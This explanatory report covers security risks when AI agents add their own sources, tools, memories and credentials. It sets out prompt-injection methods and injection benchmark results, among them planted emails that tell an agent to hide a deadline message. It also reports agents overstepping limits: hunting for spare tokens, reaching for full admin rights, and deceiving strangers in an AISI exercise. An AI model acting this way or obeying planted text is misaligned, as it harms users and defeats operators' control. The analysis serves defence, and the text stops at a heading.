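# Security risks when AI systems autonomously expand their own information inputs and tools

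## How AI agents add to their own sources, tools and channels

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. A tool here means any program or service the agent can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a mail account. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which only answers questions, an agent asked to repair a program can open the files, run the tests, look up an error message on the web, change the code and run the tests again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, passes on its tool calls and keeps its records. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists types of agents now in use, including conversational assistants that run code, browsing agents that navigate the open web, and coding agents that work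 in a developer's own environment.

In the simplest setup, a person decides in advance what an AI agent may read and use, but many agents now make some of these decisions themselves. An agent expands its own access when it chooses to add a source, tool, communication channel, stored memory or credential (a password, key or token that proves to a service who is calling). These additions make agents more useful, but they are a security concern because any of them may carry text or code from someone who wants to steer the agent.

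### The agent loop

Nearly everything an agent does comes from repeating one short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and their descriptions, notes on the working environment, and the user's request. The model processes this text, called its context, and produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message.

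In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the software. The model requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds the README's contents to the text the model uses to choose its next step. One user request can lead to hundreds of such calls. When the text grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so material from early in a task can still influence later steps.

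Codex labels parts of the prompt by role, and system instructions carry more weight than a user's message. But the model receives the whole prompt as one sequence, which exposes it to prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent, and indirect when it is in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool's output.

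### Seven ways of widening access

AI agents most commonly add sources by searching the web and following links. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers tools that let a model write its own queries and fetch pages. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* describes a February 2026 version in which Claude also writes short programs to sort and cross-check the results before they enter its context. The user does not choose the pages or the programs.

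An agent can also look for tools in a registry. Many tools now come through MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. Docker's *Dynamic MCP* documents an experimental feature that lets an agent find and add such servers during a conversation, without manual configuration. The agent gets one tool that searches a catalogue by name or description and another that adds a server to the session if it is in the catalogue. In a demonstration by Docker, an agent found and added a server for the search engine DuckDuckGo, then ran a search with it. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a comparable search function.

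An MCP server added to Codex can change its list of tools during a conversation, so the agent's toolset may grow even if neither the user nor the agent asked for more tools. Codex's sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, covers only commands that Codex runs through its own shell tool. Bolin explains that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

Coding agents install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, and load skills, which are written instructions, often with code, for learning a task. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and two other harnesses handle skills. At the start of a session, the harness scans its skill folders and shows the model only names and short descriptions. It loads a skill's full instructions only if the model decides from these that the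 skill applies. Someone still has to put the skills in the folder. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) removed that step in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* by giving agents search tools over 34,198 skills from public code repositories and letting them pick five for each task.

Some agents write their own tools and keep them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies such agents, including one modelled on Alita, a framework that packages the tools an agent makes during one task so that it can use them in others. The paper represents an agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), where M is the model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow. After each task, the agent becomes θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback on the result. The agent therefore starts its next task with any tools or memories that f has added.

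Memory is the least visible of the things agents add for themselves. Claude Code and Codex both load instruction files, which people commonly write, at the start of every session. Claude Code also writes notes for itself and reloads them in later sessions, as Dong and colleagues describe.

An agent may simply come across credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal log in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking, it began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Any token it found might have belonged to a different job with different permissions.

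Agents also contact other agents. Claude Code, for example, can start subagents that do part of the work and report back. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a systematisation of research on attacks against agents, lists messaging between agents as a common tool, along with web browsing and code execution. An agent with internet access can also open channels that nobody planned, for instance by posting on a public site that other agents read.

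### What the operator allowed

Whether an addition is a fault depends on what the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, had permitted. Permitted and unpermitted additions can look alike in practice. For example, a coding agent may run the same command to install a package in either case.

- **Access granted in advance.** The project's manifest, the file that lists the packages a program needs, already contains this one. A person made the choice and the agent carries it out.
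- **Access chosen within a general permission.** The operator's instruction was "install what you need". The agent fills in the particulars, and nobody has approved this package by name.
- **Access taken without permission.** The operator ruled out new software, or set a task that gave the agent no reason to think it could install any.

The command is the same in each case, so a log of commands alone is not enough to tell the cases apart. Docker's catalogue is an example of the second case. Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool* recommends the catalogue to developers who want the agent to decide while running which outside services it needs, and advises those who want a fixed set to declare each server themselves. The search for spare tokens is an example of the third case.

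General permissions cause most of the problems, because someone has to judge what they cover. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks riskier actions before they run, in place of a human approver. Anthropic lets auto mode install packages that the project's manifest already declares. Otherwise, with few such exceptions, the classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches" therefore does not authorise deleting branches (lines of development) on a shared server. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it pursues the user's goal with steps the user would not have approved. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, because it interpreted an earlier approval or a loosely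 worded request too broadly.

An agent can also have permission to add something but go beyond what was permitted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, is harder to classify. AISI gave agents in a hacking exercise internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of them used that access in July 2026 to act against real people and organisations. The internet access falls under the first case, since AISI had granted it. The choice of which tools to download would fall under the second. Approaching strangers under false identities falls under the third, even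 though the agents did not break out of their sandbox and AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

The network settings alone would permit all of this. It exceeds the agent's permission only if permission is limited to the purpose for which it was granted, which is how people normally understand it. A contractor with a key to a house, for example, may not go through the owner's letters. Network settings do not usually record a purpose, so an agent can exceed its permission without getting past any technical barrier. An operator who has seen no break-out therefore cannot conclude that the agent stayed within bounds.

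### Why developers allow it

One reason agents add tools as they work is that nobody can list in advance every tool a long task will need. Loading every available tool also takes up room in the model's context, and Anthropic's *Tool search* warns that models choose tools less accurately once more than 30 to 50 are loaded. In Anthropic's comparison, loading all the tool descriptions at the start used about 77,000 tokens (units of text) before any work began, while a search tool that fetches descriptions on demand used about 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, the search tool raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Because the developer supplies the whole library, these gains are evidence for letting an agent choose among many vetted tools, but little evidence about tools from strangers.

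*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 pairings of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected for each task. With those skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of the pairings, the agent also wrote its own skills first and then worked with only those. Its pass rate was 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes they contained confidently stated errors.

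Liu and colleagues then tested agents that find skills for themselves. They used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work for which nobody had prepared skills. The figures are the percentage of tasks passed.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, no skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| SkillsBench, skills selected by people | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
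| SkillsBench, agent searches public skills only | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, no skills | 57.7 | 46.6 | 44.7 |
| Terminal-Bench, agent searches public skills | 61.4 | 50.6 | 44.2 |
| Terminal-Bench, agent also adapts what it finds | 65.5 | 56.2 | 49.1 |

On SkillsBench, searching public skills raised Claude's score by three points, while the other two models did slightly worse than with no skills. On Terminal-Bench, results were better where the public collection held more relevant material, and the largest gains came when the agent first attempted the task and then rewrote the skills it had found to fit. Searching for skills therefore helps, at least for these models from early 2026, but much less than a well-chosen skill from a person who knows the task. Dong and colleagues have designed a comparison that covers newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but have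 not yet published results.

The other reason is that asking for approval interrupts the user. Claude Code used to ask its users before it ran commands or changed files, and users approved 97% of the prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and reports that auto mode users at its team and enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned users to auto mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of user who switches it on. Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic names, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their work in the morning, so the agents have nobody to ask about each package.

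### Who might manipulate an agent

Dehghantanha classifies adversaries by what they control. An outsider with no special access can only talk to the agent or send it links. A malicious content provider controls something the agent may read, such as a web page, a document or the responses of an online service, and never needs to deal with the agent's user. A supply-chain attacker tampers with components the agent depends on, for example by publishing a plugin that works as advertised until a certain phrase triggers an attack. Insiders can alter prompts and settings directly, and an attacker who takes over a service the agent already trusts inherits that trust. Agents that widen their own access are mostly exposed to malicious content providers and supply-chain attackers, because both can put something in a public place and wait for an agent to pick it up.

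Hostile text can be planted by a person, by software or by another AI agent. In the AISI exercise, one agent placed instructions where it expected other people's coding assistants to read them. An agent can also pass on an attack it did not start. A subagent with a harmless assignment may read an injected instruction while working, and its report goes straight into the context of the agent that assigned the work. Anthropic therefore checks subagents when they return their results.

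## Why reading and connecting more exposes an agent to manipulation

The theoretical case that wider access makes an agent easier to manipulate has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. It learns in training to treat them differently, but no rule in the software enforces the difference.
2. Adversaries write some of the text that the agent reads.
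3. The agent acts with its user's authority, which may cover files, accounts and passwords.
4. So whoever writes what the agent reads may be able to borrow that authority.

A new page, tool or message channel gives more people a chance to write something the agent will read. A new tool or credential may also increase what a successful attacker can do through the agent.

### One stream of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes an ordinary model call as F(p‖d), meaning that the model F receives the prompt p and the data d joined end to end. If d is a bug report, its author can add a line addressed to the model. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says he coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command.

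Current language models have no fixed rule that separates instructions from data, though engineers have built such rules into other systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and two security groups, gives several examples. One is the prepared statement, which programmers can use to prevent SQL injection. It keeps the command separate from untrusted text, so the database never interprets that text as a command. Another is the no-execute bit, which marks parts of memory as data that the processor must not run.

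Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines as ranking third-party content below both system and user instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this training reduces injection but doesn't eliminate it. Most of the tests in that review used models on their own, so they are weaker evidence about deployed agents.

A blanket rule to ignore instructions in outside material would make many agents useless. A coding agent has to follow the build steps in a README, and skills and MCP tool descriptions are instructions by design. Web browsers face a similar problem because an open page can load code from other sites, but the page's owner usually specifies the code's address, and the browser can restrict what the code does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent often cannot establish where an instruction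 came from, and that the instruction hierarchy cannot guarantee that the instruction's effects will be restricted.

Before 2023, researchers mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could instead put instructions where an application was likely to retrieve them, without ever interacting with the application directly. The paper demonstrated this on real products, including Bing's chat service, and compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. By that comparison, an agent that searches the open web accepts code from anyone who can publish a page.

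### Borrowed authority

Computer scientists described the problem of borrowed authority long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. When a customer named that file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

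The compiler had permission to write to the billing file and used that permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy called it a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources and could not specify which one to use for each file.

The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler a new permission. An agent's permissions change in the same way when it picks up a credential partway through a task. A planted instruction that the agent read an hour earlier, when it could do little harm, may still be in its context when the credential lets it act on the instruction.

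Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would then have used the customer's token for the customer's file, and the attempt to overwrite the bills would have failed. This is harder to arrange for an agent because its context mixes requests from several people in ordinary prose, whereas the compiler received the file name as a separate input.

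*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports such confusion with no attacker present. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and another, to write to an outsider, that the user had not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the count fell to 12 for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Clear instructions and better models therefore help a good deal, at least when nobody is trying to deceive the agent.

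*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out security principles that include least privilege and complete mediation (reproduced for a university security course in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Least privilege gives a program only the access its present task needs, which limits the damage from an error. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and therefore a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Agent harnesses ordinarily lack this. A harness can identify the model as the source of a tool call, but not whose sentence led the model to request it.

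People are deceived too, and an employee who pays a forged invoice is also a confused deputy. Organisations survive such mistakes partly because they limit what one employee can do alone. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the same for computers, and give the example of a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. Their survival is a good reason not to demand that agents be impossible to deceive, but it doesn't justify giving agents broad authority. Agents may also share weaknesses more widely than employees do. Emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian optimised against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked more often than not on models from OpenAI and Google.

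### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. A mail agent can have all three from the start, because the inbox is private, anyone who knows the address can put text in it, and the agent can send messages. An attacker could email the agent and ask it to forward the user's password-reset emails. If it complied, the attacker could take over the user's other accounts.

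An agent with only two of the properties is much less useful to a data thief. If it cannot communicate with the outside, a planted instruction may make it collect private data but cannot make it send that data out. According to Willison, vendors have usually responded to reported cases by blocking the route through which data could leave. That fix fails if the agent can open another route, and an agent that widens its own access can gain whichever property it lacks.

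| What the agent starts with | What it adds | What this supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Private data and outside communication | A web search for background | Text that strangers wrote |
| Private data and untrusted content | A tool that fetches web addresses | A way to send data, since a web request can carry information to the site's owner |
| Untrusted content and outside communication | A password from a configuration file | Access to private data |

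Each of these additions could be a reasonable step in an ordinary task, so a person who approved them one at a time might never notice the combination. Sometimes a single addition supplies the whole combination. Willison cites an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public bug reports, open private projects and publish proposed changes.

Tools also expose an agent in two ways, through the code they run and the output they return. The code may have access to files and networks that were not part of the model's request. The output enters the model's context, and the model may follow any instructions it contains. Dehghantanha therefore excludes tool outputs from the trusted computing base, the components whose failure would undermine the security of the whole system.

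Protecting an agent from malicious tool code does little to protect it from hostile content, and the reverse is also true. A search engine with sound code can still return a hostile page, and sandboxing the search engine doesn't change what the page says. Filtering a calculator's answers won't reveal that its code is copying the user's files, because the answers can still be correct.

The trifecta is a test for data theft only. Hardy's customer destroyed the billing records without taking any data out. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files or spend money can do serious harm without access to private data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) makes the wider point that text that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to change a database.

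### How exposure grows with reading

A small risk per page accumulates as an agent reads more pages. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1 page in 1,000 is hostile and 1 attack in 100 works. Each page then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of compromising the agent. If the pages are independent, the chance of at least one compromise after n pages is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| Pages read | If 1 attack in 100 works | If 1 attack in 1,000 works |
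|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

The right-hand column shows a model that resists attacks ten times better. It can read ten times as much for the same risk, but the risk still rises with every page. Dividing the pages among several agents doesn't reduce the chance that at least one is compromised, so a company with 1,000 agents that each read 100 pages faces the same chance as a company with one agent that reads 100,000.

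Real pages are not independent, which can raise or lower the result. Attackers choose where to publish, so a search for a popular software package may return far more hostile pages than a random sample of the web would. But an agent that keeps returning to the same ten documentation sites adds little new exposure with each visit.

Attacks on the same model may also succeed or fail together. Suppose that every hostile page carries the same attack, and that there is a 1% chance the model always falls for it and a 99% chance it never does. An agent that reads 100,000 pages will meet the attack about 100 times, but its chance of compromise is 1%. It would be 63% if each encounter had an independent 1% chance of success. The average company is therefore safer than the table suggests, but the worst outcome is much worse, because nearly every agent that runs on that model and reads that widely would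 be compromised.

### What additional sources protect against

Reading more also has a security benefit, because sources can correct each other. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

Comparing three pages helps an agent catch factual errors because it can discard an answer that disagrees with the other two. But this doesn't protect it from malicious instructions, because a single hostile page can take over the agent that is doing the comparing. If each page has a small chance r of carrying an attack that works, reading three pages instead of one raises the risk of injection from r to about 3r, even though it cuts the agent's factual error by almost three-quarters.

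An agent with a short, closed list of sources avoids much of this exposure, but it depends heavily on those sources and on how well they were vetted. If one of them is wrong, or an attacker takes it over, the agent may have nothing to compare it with.

Some attacks also consist of false claims, which an agent can check only if it has access to more information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. A filter that looks for hidden instructions is the wrong defence, because the agent needs to know whether the approval is real. An agent with access to the department's approval records could check, but one that must disregard all outside claims would also turn down genuine refunds.

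The same paper tested whether a record of earlier requests helps an agent recognise a request that exceeds what its user delegated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of such requests without the record and 7.0% with it. The improvement was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%, and for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%. The record made all three agents safer, but it came from legitimate exchanges, and how much an added source improves security depends largely on who can write to it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who could shape the early exchanges might use them to prepare a later request.

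Corroboration also fails when sources copy each other. Greshake and colleagues mention an early case in which search chatbots cited one another for the same misinformation, with no attacker involved. An attacker can produce the same effect deliberately. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that plants false material in one, three or five of the ten passages an agent retrieves.

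Counting how many pages agree gives an agent little protection if it doesn't check who is behind them. If ten independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, six or more will be wrong together only about 0.015% of the time. But if an attacker controls five of the ten, the false answer gets a majority if at least one of the other five is wrong, which happens 41% of the time.

### Six classes of manipulation

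*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) classifies hostile content by the part of the agent's work it targets.

| Class of trap | Target | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands where software reads them and people do not see them |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Uses slanted or authoritative wording to influence a conclusion |
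| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Plants false or hostile material in stored memories or knowledge bases |
| Behavioural control | Action | Gives commands that make the agent misuse its tools or reveal data |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Exploits the way many agents react to the same signals or to each other |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent to exploit the biases of the person who supervises it |

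Semantic manipulation doesn't rely on commands, so perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop it. A claim on a product page that the product is the industry standard may influence an agent's recommendation the same way it influences a shopper's choice. The natural defence is to check such claims against other sources, provided that those sources are honest.

Several of the traps also defeat attempts to corroborate what an agent reads. In a Sybil attack, one person invents many identities to influence a collective decision. A compositional fragment trap splits a hostile instruction into harmless-looking pieces that become an attack only when agents combine them, so gathering more sources completes the instruction. A site can also detect that its visitor is an agent and show it a different page from the one a person would see, so someone who opens the same address to check the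 agent's work may find nothing wrong.

The evidence for the six classes is uneven. Franklin and colleagues describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than some of the others. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* quotes a post in which Franklin says every type has a documented proof of concept. The two statements are compatible, because an attack can have a proof of concept without anyone using it.

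### Whether injection can be ruled out

If models learned to separate instructions from data perfectly, most of the argument for injection risk would no longer hold. Three papers from 2026 prove limits on what defences can achieve, but all three results are narrower than they first appear.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) considers models that use the same function to turn trusted and untrusted text into numerical vectors. The word "write" gets the same initial vector whether a developer or an attacker typed it. If part of the model has to infer from a vector whether the source was trusted, and trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of vectors and 1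 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time.

Training can cover only a finite number of ways to encode a message, and an attacker can keep inventing new ones. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside a model trained this way can guarantee that its decisions about tools, refusals and memory will stay the same when a message's encoding changes but its meaning doesn't.

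A model without a guarantee may still resist the attacks it meets. In the paper's test, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, refused all five attacks. The property in the theorem also differs from resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however the attacker encoded it, would satisfy the property. The theorem therefore gives weaker support for the claim that "perfect prevention is impossible" than the paper suggests.

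*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. A prompt counts as safe if the model's behaviour on it departs from what is acceptable by less than a set threshold. An ideal filter would leave every safe prompt unchanged and turn every other prompt into a safe one. The paper proves that no filter can do both if it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and the space of prompts has no gaps. Under these conditions, some prompt exactly on the threshold has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt on the threshold unchanged, even though that prompt does not count as safe.

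A computer has checked this proof line by line. But a prompt on the threshold may be only barely unacceptable, and Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through. The theorem does not cover better training, filters that block a prompt outright, checks on the model's output or human review.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider two situations that look identical to an agent, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has faked the circumstances. The agent must act with the same probability p in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add to 1. An agent that acts 10% of the time in such cases blocks 90% of the attacks and also 90% of the legitimate requests. This argument does not depend on how a model processes text, so a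 human clerk with the same information would face the same tradeoff.

The proof does not show that such pairs of situations always exist. If the agent can tell the two situations apart, for example by checking a cryptographic signature from the department head, it no longer faces the dilemma in that case. How much of the problem remains depends on how many claims the agent can verify.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures, but does not prove, that better training will not solve the problem because persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. As evidence, it points out that attackers have repeatedly got past defences built into image classifiers and, later, language models. The paper recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing limits outside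 it. None of the three proofs rules out this approach, but someone still has to write the limits, and the right ones change with each task a user sets.

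## Experiments on hostile web pages, stored memories and messages

The proofs don't show how often attacks work in practice. Researchers measure this by planting hostile text where an agent will read it and counting how often the agent follows the instructions in it. They have run many tests with web pages, documents and emails, fewer with stored memory, and fewer still with messages between agents.

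### How an injection test works

The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising an inbox, and plants text in material the agent must read to do it. The tester also decides in advance what action the attacker wants, such as a payment to a certain account. The attack success rate is usually the share of attempts in which the agent takes that action. Some studies instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, which can be far higher for the same agent.

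AgentDojo (2024), an early benchmark of this kind, has 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking, and 629 test cases that pair a task with an attack. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission that include 13 AgentDojo tasks. In these tests, an agent fails if it carries out any part of the planted instruction or refuses the user's harmless request. Without the second rule, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. The testers wrote imitation tools that only simulate actions such as sending money, which keeps the test from harming anyone but makes it less realistic.

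Older benchmarks no longer distinguish between the best models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports the model's safety tests, says Claude models have saturated most public injection benchmarks. Anthropic retired one of them, Agent Red Teaming, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. A model may resist a fixed set of old attacks only because its developers have addressed those particular attacks.

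### A public competition

To collect new attacks, the security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool and help from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 models and 41 scenarios. Agents used tools such as shopping or banking services in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard in 8.

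In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the agent's tool calls include the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also judges whether the agent's reply hides the attack from the user. In those scenarios, an agent that took the harmful action but mentioned it to the user would not count as compromised, so the competition may understate how often agents obey planted instructions.

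The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could look at an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded. Seeing only the 3.2% or only the 12.8% could give a reader the wrong idea of how hard the agents were to attack.

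Participants could also revise an attack after seeing it fail, or try one that had worked on another model. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked by the end. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, which supports the worry that agents built on different models share weaknesses.

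The ranking of models is less certain than the finding that all of them were vulnerable. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. Most models also ran without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it acts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it.

Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they wanted. A stranger who publishes a web page usually knows neither. However, participants had only one turn to influence the agent, so they could not build up an attack over several exchanges.

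### Newer models on the same kind of attack

Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark for newer models. It selected attacks that worked on many models and ran them unchanged, so the benchmark doesn't test attackers who adapt to the model. The July card uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table gives the probability, in percent, that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

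| Model | Edition | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | | | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2 | | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | | | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5 | | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July | | | 5.9 |
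| Muse Spark | July | | | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1 | | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | | | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | | | 43.9 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust non-Anthropic model in the September test. Most of the others were between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without Anthropic's dedicated injection filters and ran the other models through their public services, which may have their own filters. The Claude models' lead is therefore unlikely to come from those dedicated filters. But Anthropic publishes the comparison in its system cards, and all these figures come from one testing company.

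Opus 5's result rose from 2.0% in the July edition to 4.8% in the September edition, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed the test conditions. It now requires outside testers to keep on the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and when a classifier flags a possible cyberattack, the older Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead of the newer model. Anthropic found that these fallbacks did not make Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 less robust on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the likelier reason for the rise. If so, the July figure had become too optimistic in less than six weeks.

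Attackers' success also varied with the kind of work. Within 15 attempts, 4.1% of attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. These figures do not cover the newest Claude, since Anthropic announced the next version in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### How a small rate grows

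Few attackers stop after one attempt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows the results if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

| Attempts allowed | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
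| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

An attack that fails more than 95% of the time on the first try succeeds more often than not within 100 tries. But measured success grows more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent, probably because scenarios differ. An agent may fall for almost any competent attack in one scenario and resist nearly all of them in another, where a hundredth attempt adds little. Success against GPT-5.6 Sol also grows more slowly. Attacks on it succeed 3.1% of the time on the first attempt, which would become 38% after 15 independent attempts, but Gray Swan measured 20.0%.

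VentureBeat reports a more extreme contrast from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts worked. In a test with a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single success rate for the model would hide this difference, and the same agent may need to both write code and use a browser.

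An attacker can target many people at once instead of attacking one person repeatedly. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. If a thousand agents each had a 0.1% chance of obeying the email, the attack would succeed once on average.

### Attackers who learn

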